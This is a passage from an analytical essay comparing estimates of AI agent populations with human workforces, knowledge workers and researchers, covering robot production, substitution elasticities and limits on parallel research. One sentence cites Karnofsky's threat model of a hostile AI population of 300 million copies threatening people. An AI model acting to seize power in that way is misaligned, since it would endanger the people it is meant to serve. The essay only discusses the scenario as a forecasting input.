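| Employed full time | no comparable figure | – | 135 million | 74% |

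Choosing between the labour force and employment hardly matters, because unemployment is low and steady. ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) put it at 5% for 2024. Using the working-age population instead of employment lowers the ratio of AIs to humans by about 40%. That difference is real but small compared with the fivefold range in Li and Bye's count of AI agents.

For a claim about how much of today's work AI could do, employment is the right total, ideally in full-time equivalents. A person counts as employed after one hour of paid work in the survey week, so the headcount overstates the amount of labour. The number of full-time workers understates it, because it leaves out part-timers' hours. If America's 26 million part-timers work half a full-time week, the country has about 148 million full-time equivalents, and the 100 million AIs equal 68% of that total.

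The working-age population suits Karnofsky's argument better, because a hostile AI population would threaten people whether or not they had jobs. His figure of 5 billion roughly matches a count that stops at age 64. His 300 million copies equal 4.8% of the ILO's total for the working-age population and 8.3% of its total for people with jobs.

### Physical work and robots

A software instance cannot do physical work such as picking fruit or mending a roof. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, slightly fewer are in industry, which includes construction and mining, and about half are in services. Much service work is also physical, since services include drivers, cleaners, cooks and nurses. In the United States, farming employs less than 2% of workers and services nearly four fifths, but Epoch AI classifies only about a third of job tasks as ones that could be done remotely.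 AI labour could therefore equal the whole workforce in hours and still be unable to do most of the workforce's tasks.

Farming employs a quarter of the world's workers but accounts for only about 4% of the value of world output, so headcounts exaggerate how much of the economy AIs miss if they cannot farm. Farming is still essential, though, because everybody has to eat.

Robots could eventually do the physical work, but manufacturers make very few suitable ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. They also made 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Production of humanoids has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière do not trust that trend, because it started from a few hundred machines and most buyers want humanoids for research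 or marketing.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, although an American car plant can be converted in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that allow a small, fast motor to lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every reducer went to humanoids. They think that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

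One robot may not equal one worker. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, although they might work 20 hours a day. A robot working those hours would work 7,300 hours a year, compared with a person's 2,000, and would be worth between 0.4 and 1.2 full-time workers at tasks it can do. Each year's production of three million robots would then add the labour of 1.1 to 3.7 million people, or at most 0.1% of world employment.

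That could change quickly if production kept growing. If it reached 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, factories would have made a billion humanoids by late 2038, ignoring robots that wear out. If production doubled every two years instead, they would reach a billion in 2044. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build more robots, which could bring both dates forward.

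But factories may not want the robots as soon as they exist. A machine that is 99% reliable is out of action for about five hours a month, and IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers expect 99.99%. Agility, which makes humanoid robots, says it has reached that level in some specific applications, though not with a general-purpose robot. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is that robots can rarely handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining.

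AI might raise physical output before robots arrive. Forethought points out that human physical labour is less productive than it could be, so AI could help by directing the people who do it. This gain would not appear as extra workers in any AI count.

### Why 10% more labour need not mean 10% more output

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and AI adds the labour of 10 more. In the simplest case, AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, so the economy now has the labour of 110 workers. A standard production function for this case is:

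Y = K^0.4 × (H + D)^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment), H is human labour and D is digital labour. The exponent 0.6 is roughly the share of income that goes to workers. If capital stays the same, output is multiplied by 1.1^0.6, a rise of only 5.9%, because more workers share the same equipment. For output to rise by the full 10%, capital would have to grow by 10% as well.

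Physical work can be a bottleneck even when there is plenty of capital. Suppose 34 of the 100 workers do remote work at computers, 66 do physical work, and the ten AIs can only join the 34. If the economy needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, as with architects and builders, the AIs add nothing to output, because the builders can't put up more houses just because there are more drawings.

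Output rises only if people change jobs. If about seven of the 34 become builders, both kinds of labour rise by 10%, and so does output. Once all 34 have moved, physical labour has grown from 66 to 100, so output can't rise by more than 52%, however many AIs there are.

Most economies are more flexible than that. Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for fixed proportions and infinite for perfect substitutes. Epoch AI, in an essay on automating remote work, uses a function in which σ is constant:

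Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is remote work and N is all other work. Both are measured here relative to their present levels, so they start at 1. The share of remote work, α, is 0.34, and technology, A, stays at 1. Ten AIs raise R to 1 + 10/34, or 1.294. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and output becomes 1 / (0.34/1.294 + 0.66), or 1.084, an increase of 8.4%.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger AI populations, assuming that people stay in their present jobs and that capital keeps pace with labour.

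| AI labour relative to all human labour | Perfect substitutes | σ = 10 | σ = 0.5 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10% | +9.9% | +8.4% | 0 |
| 100% | +100% | +96% | +34% | 0 |
| 1,000% | +1,000% | +909% | +49% | 0 |

When AIs equal 10% of the workforce, the elasticity (σ) makes little difference unless the proportions are strictly fixed, but at 1,000% it matters more than the number of AIs. With σ at 0.5, going from as many AIs as workers to ten times as many raises the gain only from 34% to 49%, so a much larger ratio of AIs to workers can add surprisingly little.

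### If AI did all the remote work

Epoch AI used this function to estimate how much the American economy would grow if AI automated remote work. It multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that about half of the people displaced by AI would move into other work. Output roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. Over a decade, these increases would mean average growth of more than 7% and more than 25% a year, respectively. Epoch AI considers the larger increase more likely.

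Almost all of the range comes from σ. Under the essay's other assumptions, and with a hundredfold increase in remote labour, the formula gives the following results:

| σ | Output as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 1.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 31 |

A reader who finds 10 implausible would therefore still get tenfold growth with σ at 1.5. The important question is whether σ is above or below about 1.

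The evidence on that is indirect. The essay treats 0.5, which comes from studies of how readily people swap food for other goods, as a pessimistic lower bound. The elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour may be a better match. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be closer to 4 because studies with low estimates were more likely to be published. But these estimates come from economies where the balance between skilled and unskilled workers changed fairly slowly, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if one kind of labour grew a hundredfold.

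The highest values of σ rely on data from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, but GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the function to data from this period gives a σ of 12.9, which the essay says to take with "a huge grain of salt". The caution is justified because most of those workers kept doing the same tasks from home. The pandemic showed that many jobs didn't need an office, but it didn't show that extra computer work could make up for a shortage of builders.

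The essay acknowledges that the pandemic may have only revealed how much work was already remote, and replies that automating this work would still have a large effect. It would, but the effect would be much smaller than the essay's preferred estimate. With σ at 0.5, output would triple instead of doubling if the remote share were 50% rather than 34%, still far short of tenfold growth.

Both estimates could also be too low. The function assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of labour exactly doubles output. If the larger workforce also makes more discoveries, output would more than double.

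These results apply to a far larger AI population than most current counts describe. The essay considers tens of billions of digital workers for the United States alone, and the world has about 22 times as many employed people as the United States. The essay calculates that ten billion digital workers, each using 10^14 FLOP per second, would need about 250 million H100 chips running at maximum efficiency. That is roughly 16 to 21 times what the world had in operation at the end of 2025.

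### What a small ratio means

The 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's estimate would be only about 0.2% of the world's 3.6 billion workers. The human workforce would be more than 500 times larger, well above Epoch AI's rough figure of 100 times. World employment grows by roughly 1% a year, or 36 million people, so 7 million is about ten weeks' growth. Epoch AI thinks 7 million digital workers would be too few to cause explosive economic growth even if they could do everything people do.

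Li and Bye's agents would be harder to dismiss, since they would work as many hours as 4 to 19% of the world's workers. If all those hours were useful, and the agents were as fast and as good as people, they would raise world output by about 4 to 14% with σ at 0.5. This estimate applies the American share of remote work to the whole world, which is probably generous. The gain would be very valuable, but it would happen once, and growth would stay high only if the number of agents kept multiplying.

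A small ratio may well understate AI's effect, though. A company can put its AI instances where they are most useful, while human workers are spread across all occupations. AI labour equal to 1% of the world's workforce would double the labour in an occupation that employs 1% of workers. If that occupation were research, everyone else might benefit from its discoveries. Epoch AI adds that digital workers could share what they learn on the job, so they might gain missing skills much faster than people do.

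AI labour can also be very cheap. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. The direct saving depends on how much work AI takes over. If it does 1% of all paid work at a tenth of the cost, it saves 0.9% of the world's wages. The larger effect may come from work that nobody would pay a person to do, such as checking every line of an old program. A comparison with existing jobs does not show how much of that work there is.

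01.me argues that its ratio of 0.7% understates AI's output because agents work faster than people. That argument is reasonable for an estimate that counts each running session as one employee, but not for Epoch AI's 7 million, which already accounts for speed.

Growth is the strongest reason not to dismiss a small ratio. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If OpenAI's 7 million digital workers multiplied at that rate, they would reach 10% of today's world employment in a little over three years and equal all of it in just over five. But they would still do only the tasks that AI can do. If σ is 0.5 and people stay in their present jobs, matching the whole workforce would raise output by only about a third. The forecast of explosive growth therefore depends on a fast-growing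 number of instances and also on either AI spreading into physical work or remote work replacing physical work more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies.

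## Knowledge workers and jobs done at a computer

Claims that software agents could take over office work concern work that people already do on a screen, so they don't depend on robots. The best comparison class for these claims is usually knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information. This group also passes the check of imagining it ten times larger, because the same agents could then take over only a tenth as large a share of the work.

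Knowledge workers are a difficult comparison class because published estimates of their number worldwide range from about 230 million to 1.25 billion. Agents that worked as many hours as 250 million full-time employees would be equivalent to more than the entire group by the lowest estimate, but only a fifth of it by the highest.

### Where the world totals come from

The 230 million comes from *Disruptive technologies*, a 2013 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey wanted to know how far computers could automate work that relies on complex analysis, subtle judgement and creative problem-solving, so it had good reason to count narrowly. The figure is 13 years old, and the number of people in such jobs has probably grown since.

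The highest total is from *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018*, a report by the market research firm Forrester. It defines an information worker as anyone who uses a smartphone, PC or tablet for work for an hour or more a day in a typical week, which includes Uber drivers and cashiers. Forrester had put the total at 478 million in its first report in 2012 and at 865 million for 2016. Most of that growth must reflect the spread of devices, since the world can't have added 770 million office workers in six years. The definition is sensible for a company counting customers for its tablets, but the total is a poor measure of what agents could take over, because an Uber driver may look at a phone all day while doing a job that consists of driving.

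Deloitte's technology predictions for 2025 put the number of knowledge workers at over 1.25 billion worldwide and over 100 million in the United States. The world figure matches Forrester's count of information workers, so Deloitte probably took it from there and changed "information" to "knowledge". The American figure may come from the research firm Gartner. Wonder, a research service, attributes estimates of "just over 100 million" American knowledge workers and "over 1 billion" worldwide to a Gartner survey. If so, Deloitte's two totals describe different groups, and dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

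Gartner's estimate of one billion knowledge workers has no traceable method, but its other figures suggest how broad the group is. Gartner (2021) expected 51% of knowledge workers and 32% of all employees worldwide to be working remotely by the end of that year. If every remote worker was a knowledge worker, knowledge workers made up 63% of all employees (0.32 / 0.51). The 2019 figures, 27% and 17%, also give 63%. Any remote workers outside the group would lower this share, but the matching results suggest that Gartner assumed there were hardly any.

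People who work for a wage are a little over half of the world's 3.6 billion workers, so 63% of them would be about 1.2 billion, which fits "over 1 billion" well. But Gartner defines knowledge workers as people in knowledge-intensive occupations "such as writers, accountants, or engineers", and far fewer than 63% of the world's employees do jobs of that kind. *Half of global knowledge workers will be remote*, an article in the trade magazine Inavate APAC, covers the same forecast and describes the group as people who "think for a living", including physicians and pharmacists. That definition is somewhat wider, but still much too narrow to cover 63% of employees.

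A later forecast is even harder to interpret. Gartner (2023) expected remote and hybrid knowledge workers to make up 71% of the American workforce that year. That would be about 114 million of the 161 million people with jobs, more than the 100 million knowledge workers the country is said to have. Gartner may have meant 71% of American knowledge workers, or about 71 million people.

01.me compares its digital employees with one billion knowledge workers but doesn't explain where that figure comes from. Its projections also imply a different total in some years. Dividing each year's digital workers by their stated share of knowledge workers gives a human total of 1 billion for 2028, 1.5 billion for 2031, 1.6 billion for 2032 and 1 billion again for 2033. The site's headline forecast has AI matching the world's knowledge workers in 2030, with 1.4 billion digital workers. If the human total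 stayed at one billion, AI would reach that point a little earlier.

01.me also puts the pay of all knowledge workers at $50 to $70 trillion a year. World output is a little under $120 trillion, and workers receive between half and 60% of it, so a billion knowledge workers would be earning most or all of the world's wages, leaving very little for the other 2.6 billion workers. Either the pay estimate is far too high or the group is much larger than a billion, and the first seems more likely.

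### Three ways to draw the boundary

Knowledge workers are easiest to count by occupation, because governments already publish the figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 70 million people in management, professional and related occupations, and roughly 30 million more in sales and office jobs. Together they come to about 100 million, so the popular American total may include everyone outside manual and service work. It would then include cashiers, who are in the sales group, and more than three million nurses, who are in the professional group.

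The ILO's international classification gives a similar result. Managers, professionals and technicians are roughly a fifth of the world's workers, or about 700 million people. Clerical workers bring the total to perhaps 900 million. A billion is a reasonable round number for a broad count by occupation, though that includes all schoolteachers and midwives.

A stricter approach asks whether people could do the job from home. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman did this in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, a study of the 2020 pandemic. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes nearly a thousand occupations, partly through surveys of the people who work in them. O*NET doesn't record whether a job can be done at home, so Dingel and Neiman chose answers that would rule it out. An occupation fails if the average respondent uses email less than once a month or deals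 with violent people at least once a week, or if most respondents work outdoors every day.

Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs paid 46% of all wages, so they paid about 45% more on average than other jobs. Of today's 161 million workers, 37% would be about 60 million people. Epoch AI notes that when Dingel and Neiman extended the method to other countries, the results correlated well with how many people there reported working from home during the pandemic.

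The third approach divides jobs into tasks. Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or in-person, and checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of tasks as remote, which looks close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%. But few occupations consist mainly of remote tasks. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18%.

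Epoch AI attributes the difference between the two studies to their different purposes. During the pandemic, people accepted a doctor's appointment by video as good enough, and a job counted as possible at home if it could be done there somehow. Estimating what an agent could automate requires a stricter standard.

The share of tasks can also differ from the share of working hours. Answering a letter and supervising a ward may each count as one task, although the first takes ten minutes and the second takes all day. If remote tasks took up 34% of American working hours, they would be equivalent to about 55 million jobs, but nobody has shown that they take up that much time.

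A site engineer, who makes sure that builders follow the drawings, shows how far the three approaches can diverge. By occupation, the site engineer is a knowledge worker, since engineers are professionals in the official statistics and one of Gartner's own examples. By Dingel and Neiman's method, a job that involves working outdoors every day can't be done from home, so the site engineer doesn't count. (The method classifies whole occupations, however. If the database groups site engineers with civil engineers who mostly work in offices, they could pass along with their colleagues.)

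Counting by task gives an answer in between. Suppose the site engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on calculations, orders and progress reports, and the other 24 checking measurements, inspecting concrete and settling problems with contractors. Each engineer then counts as 0.4 of a full-time computer worker. If a country has 100,000 such engineers, they count as 100,000 knowledge workers by occupation, none by the home-working test and 40,000 by task. Agents that could do the work of 20,000 full-time employees would equal a fifth of the group counted by occupation and half of it counted by task.

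The count by task is the best measure of how much work agents could do, because it includes engineers' paperwork and excludes their work inspecting concrete. But it is misleading as a measure of how many people agents could replace. An employer whose agents do all the paperwork still needs someone on site, and might keep all 100,000 engineers and have them inspect more, or manage with 60,000. The home-working test suits claims about whole jobs better, but it would include a therapist who can work by video even if the patients want a human being.

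### More hours than American knowledge workers

Li and Bye write that AI agents "could easily log more hours than all US knowledge workers combined". They take their figure of 100 million US knowledge workers from Deloitte and don't define "knowledge worker". They put frontier agents' hours at the equivalent of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, which is 1.4 to 7 times the hours 100 million knowledge workers would work.

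The vague definition matters little here. If only the 60 million people whose jobs can be done from home count, the agents' lead grows to between 2.3 and 12 times. They would still lead if compared with all 135 million full-time American workers, though only just at the low end. The post's subtitle, "The AI compute buildout could support more AI agents than the US has workers", is about the number of agents rather than their hours, and is less well supported. The estimate of 33 to 171 million frontier agents exceeds the 161 million Americans with jobs only at the very top of the range. With cheaper models, the estimate of 1.9 billion agents easily exceeds that number.

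The comparison still fails the scope test, since the chips serve the whole world, but it has some merit. Li and Bye begin with Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and ask whether AI could produce a country's worth of labour, so a country is the obvious thing to compare the agents with. They offer the American figures "for scale", and many of their readers will have a better sense of the American workforce than of the world's. The comparison misleads readers who take it to mean that agents could do all of America's office work, because customers elsewhere will want agents too. If Americans bought half the hours, they would get the equivalent of 70 to 350 million full-time employees, which could be more or less than 100 million.

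The next table repeats the comparison with the world totals and adds a version in which only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, as Li and Bye assume when they estimate revenue. Each entry is the agents' hours divided by the human group's hours, assuming everyone in the group works full-time.

| Human group | People | Frontier agents on all the chips | Frontier agents on 20% of the chips | Efficient agents on all the chips |
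|---|---|---|---|---|
| US jobs that can be done from home | 60 million | 2.3–12 | 0.5–2.3 | 130 |
| US knowledge workers, Deloitte | 100 million | 1.4–7 | 0.3–1.4 | 80 |
| World knowledge workers, McKinsey | 230 million | 0.6–3 | 0.1–0.6 | 35 |
| World knowledge workers, the usual round number | 1 billion | 0.14–0.7 | 0.03–0.14 | 8 |
| World information workers, Forrester | 1.25 billion | 0.11–0.56 | 0.02–0.11 | 6.4 |

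Compared with a billion knowledge workers, frontier agents no longer work more hours than people, even with every chip running them. For the agents to work more, the world total would have to be below 700 million, or at the low end of the range below 140 million, which is less than any published estimate. The 20% column also weakens the claim about the United States, because the agents then work more hours than 100 million people only in the upper part of the range.

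The answer is different for efficient models, whose agents could work eight times as many hours as a billion people. Whether AI could work more hours than the world's knowledge workers therefore depends more on which models are good enough for the job than on who counts as a knowledge worker. Many routine tasks may not need a frontier model, but for work that does, the billions of agents running on efficient models are irrelevant.

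### Whether there is enough work for the agents

These hours are worth counting only if someone wants the work. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up or the chips will produce a glut of agents. They point out that the leading developers' revenues have been growing faster than those of any company their size in history. But at that pace, those revenues would reach only $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, well short of the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion that the number of agents implies.

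American employers pay roughly $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries. Dingel and Neiman found that 46% of wages go to jobs that people could do from home, which comes to about $5.5 trillion. Revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion would be between half and nearly all of that. Customers in other countries would pay part of the bill, and some customers would buy work that they never paid a person to do. But businesses would still have to move an enormous amount of spending to AI within a couple of years. Even the $1 trillion would be about 18% of the American wages for jobs that can be done from home.

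In August 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos reported a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, in which one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. One in five American workers is about 32 million people. The question is unusually relevant because it covers AI replacing another person's labour, while many surveys cover only whether people use AI.

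The survey counts how many people delegate, but the demand for agents depends on how much work they delegate. If each of the 32 million handed over one hour of work a week, the total would equal 800,000 full-time jobs. To reach 28 million full-time jobs, the low end of the 20% estimate, each would have to hand over 35 hours a week. These sums leave out, among other things, customers abroad, tasks that people used to do themselves, and agents that companies run without any employee delegating to them. They still show that "one in five workers" can mean very little delegated labour.

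Spending data suggest that use of agents is growing quickly. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code took off. It reports that long sessions of agent work now dominate the traffic on chips that serve users, and that businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. This is good evidence that agents are displacing chatbots, but weaker evidence that they are displacing people, because an agent can use many tokens on a task that nobody would have assigned to an employee.

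Forecasts of adoption are more cautious. Goldman Sachs expects 12% of knowledge workers to be using AI agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040, with small and medium-sized businesses slow to adopt them. If there are a billion knowledge workers, 12% is 120 million people. To keep 33 to 171 million agents busy, each user would need to run 0.3 to 1.4 of them day and night. A programmer might manage that, since coding agents can work alone for long stretches, but someone who wants a weekly sales report would not. To keep the 1.9 billion efficient agents busy, each user would need to run about 16.

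Managers' expectations fall between the two. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in the United States, and 31% expected their organisations to redesign most of their business processes around agents within two years. Half said their organisations weren't making the workforce investments the change would require. Deloitte sells advice on such changes, and executives' plans often slip, so the 31% is probably too high.

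Falling prices may not prevent a glut. When a more efficient model halves the price of an hour of agent work, customers can buy twice as many hours for the same money, but the same chips can also supply twice as many. The share of chips in use rises only if customers spend more in total, which means buying more than twice as many hours each time the price halves. Software companies might do this because they can always test more code, but a firm that needs one audit a year won't buy a second just because the price fell.

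## Scientists, engineers and AI researchers

Lack of demand is less likely to limit the use of agents in research, where most groups have more ideas than time to test them. Some of the largest claims about AI also concern research, such as forecasts that it could achieve decades of medical progress in a few years or improve its own algorithms faster and faster. Researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so AI populations look larger compared with them than with any other group. AI labour equal to a million full-time workers would amount to 0.03% of the world's employment and 0.1% of a billion knowledge workers, but about 9% of the world's researchers and 100 times the staff of the frontier laboratories.

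These high ratios are fair if the AIs really do research. But the ratios measure labour, and progress rises much more slowly than labour when many researchers work on the same problems at once.

### Who counts as a researcher

| Group | Rough number | Claim that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| US science and engineering workforce | 35 million | AI could take over technical jobs |
| Software developers worldwide | 20–47 million | AI could write most of the world's software |
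| Researchers worldwide, in full-time equivalents | 11 million | AI could speed up science and technology in general |
| AI researchers worldwide | tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand | AI could speed up AI research as a field |
| Frontier laboratory staff | 10,000 | AI could speed up work on the most capable models |

The US National Science Foundation counts 35 million people, roughly a quarter of American workers, because it includes nurses, electricians, mechanics and others who need technical skills but often have no degree. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, uses a stricter definition and counts only about 18 million scientists and engineers among the EU's 200 million or so workers. Most people in either group apply existing knowledge and produce little that is new, so neither count is a good comparison for a claim about the pace of discovery.

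Estimates of the number of software developers differ mainly in whether they include amateurs. The software company JetBrains estimates that there are about 20 million professional developers worldwide, while the research firm SlashData gets 47 million by including students and hobbyists. Few developers do research, although much of the daily work in AI research is programming.

The standard definition of a researcher in any field comes from the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to measuring research and development, which UNESCO also follows. It covers professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, including doctoral students but not technicians or support staff. UNESCO found 8.9 million full-time equivalent researchers in 2018, 13.7% more than in 2014, and growth at that rate would bring the total to about 11 million in 2026. China has well over 2 million, the EU about 2 million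 and the United States roughly 1.5 million. The choice of definition can change these counts substantially, as China's fell by more than a quarter in a single year when it adopted the manual's definition in 2009.

A full-time equivalent in these statistics is the share of a working year that someone spends on research. A lecturer who spends 40% of the year on research and the rest on teaching counts as 0.4, and nobody counts as more than one, regardless of hours worked. The total is therefore smaller than the headcount. Japan, for example, has more than 900,000 researchers but only about 700,000 full-time equivalents. AI instances don't divide their time between research and teaching, so full-time equivalents are the fair figure to compare with AI labour. A university with 1,000 such lecturers has the research labour of 400 full-time researchers. Adding AI labour equivalent to another 400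 full-time researchers would double that, but would look like an increase of only 40% if compared with the headcount.

There is no agreed count of AI researchers. The *Global AI Talent Report* of 2019 found about 22,400 people who had published at 21 leading AI conferences in the previous year, and the field is much larger now. Counting authors includes students who wrote one paper and then left the field, and misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret. A plausible count today is several tens of thousands, or a few hundred thousand if it includes engineers who apply known methods.

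Epoch AI's figure of 10,000 for the frontier laboratories includes every employee, so the number of researchers must be lower. It also dates from 2025, and the laboratories have probably hired many people since. Their researchers are still the most relevant group for claims about frontier models, because very few people elsewhere have the computing power to do research on those models.

### Two forecasts and their human numbers

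Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the comparison with laboratory staff in a 2024 series of essays. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the announcement of a talk he gave about them, contains the central claim: "Hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) In the essays, Aschenbrenner expected this by about the end of 2027 and estimated that the AI workforce would equal 100 million human researchers. He compared it with the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory, so research labour would grow more than 100,000-fold. He predicted that a decade's progress in algorithms would then take a year or less.

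The scope of this comparison is sound because it matches one company's AIs with one company's researchers. But 100,000 times the labour produces only about ten times the pace, so Aschenbrenner allowed for a severe loss of efficiency, which readers can easily miss beside a number like 100 million.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader claim, that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They therefore compare AI with all the world's researchers, whom they number at roughly ten million, close to UNESCO's total. They imagine starting with 100,000 AI systems working as expert-level researchers. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the models' efficiency tenfold, so the AI population could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, AI researchers would outnumber human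 researchers after about 17 months and all 8 billion living people after three and a half years. In their cautious scenario, with 5-fold annual growth, the first milestone would take almost three years and the second seven. Only the first matters much for research, because very few of the 8 billion people are researchers.

They do not assume that most AI works on research, only that a significant fraction does. Their model requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade to produce a century's progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In the cautious scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, which they calculate would be enough for more than 300 years' worth of progress. (A later passage gives ten-billion-fold for the slower case, which doesn't match their own table.)

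### A thousand times the researchers

Two people can dig two ditches in the time that one person digs one. Two researchers may make the same discovery, or one may spend the week waiting for the other's result. A common way to model this parallelisation penalty is:

effective research input = N^λ

N is the number of researchers relative to today, and λ (lambda) measures how well work can be divided among them. The pace of research rises in proportion to the number of researchers if λ is 1, and doesn't rise at all if λ is 0. Between those values, each added researcher contributes less than the last, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

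| λ | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Output per researcher, compared with today | Increase in researchers that doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 100% | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 13% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 3.2% | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 0.4% | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 2 times | 0.2% | 1,024 times |

These figures describe a single point in time. Progress also tends to slow over time because researchers make the easier discoveries first, which economists call "fishing out". Maintaining a steady pace then takes more and more effort.

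Forecasters disagree widely about λ. In an October 2026 post on teams of AI agents, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's model of an intelligence explosion assumes twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. He finds an even stronger assumption in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, where doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1.4, so a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up progress almost 14,000-fold. Chan and colleagues may not mean the assumption to apply to so large an increase, but it is hard to believe that any increase in numbers alone could have that effect.

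Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he considers this very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. With a thousand times as many researchers, his range implies a speed-up of 32 to 126 times. Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten times the pace from 100,000 times the labour implies a λ of only 0.2.

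We can test the claim of a century of progress in a decade the same way. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate for ten years and discoveries do not get harder. With λ at 0.5, a 600-fold increase gives about 73 years of progress, and a ten-million-fold increase gives thousands of years. With λ at 0.2, the ten-million-fold increase gives only about 75 years. All of these figures would be lower if discoveries got harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion therefore holds by a wide margin at Ord's values of λ but probably fails at 0.2.

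The choice of human group also matters less when λ is low, so exactly who counts as an AI researcher may be less important than it seems. If the comparison class is set at 10,000 people and the right number is 100,000, the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten. But the predicted pace is wrong by a factor of only 3.2 if λ is 0.5, and 1.6 if λ is 0.2.

The penalty applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed, and a worker count can hide how much of each there is. An AI worker count of a million could mean a million instances at human speed or 20,000 instances at 50 times human speed. Suppose either fleet replaces a laboratory's 10,000 people and λ is 0.5. The million instances are 100 times as many researchers, so research goes ten times as fast. The 20,000 instances are only twice as many, which alone would make research 1.4 times as fast, but each works 50 times as fast as a person,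 so the total speed-up is about 70 times. Much of that advantage disappears if the researchers have to wait for experiments.

### A limit on how many can help

With a fixed λ, adding researchers always helps a little. Even with λ at 0.2, a quadrillion times as many researchers would make research a thousand times faster. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

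Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. Suppose today's methods let 50,000 researchers work productively on AI algorithms. A million AI researchers would achieve no more than 50,000 would. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold a year while better methods doubled the limit each year, after two years there would be 625 million AI researchers, but only 200,000 could work productively.

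Whether progress takes off depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the growing research workforce, Trammell's model gives the usual explosion. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

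Part of the limit comes from the experiments. A training run includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any single run. Running every possible experiment at once isn't feasible either. Trammell calculates that just storing all the possible versions of a 10-trillion-parameter model, at one bit per parameter, would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

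To be useful, a million researchers also have to pursue different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. AIs may coordinate much better than people, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to raise the limit on coordination a great deal, but only once. Their similarity is also a drawback, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He thinks further training should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

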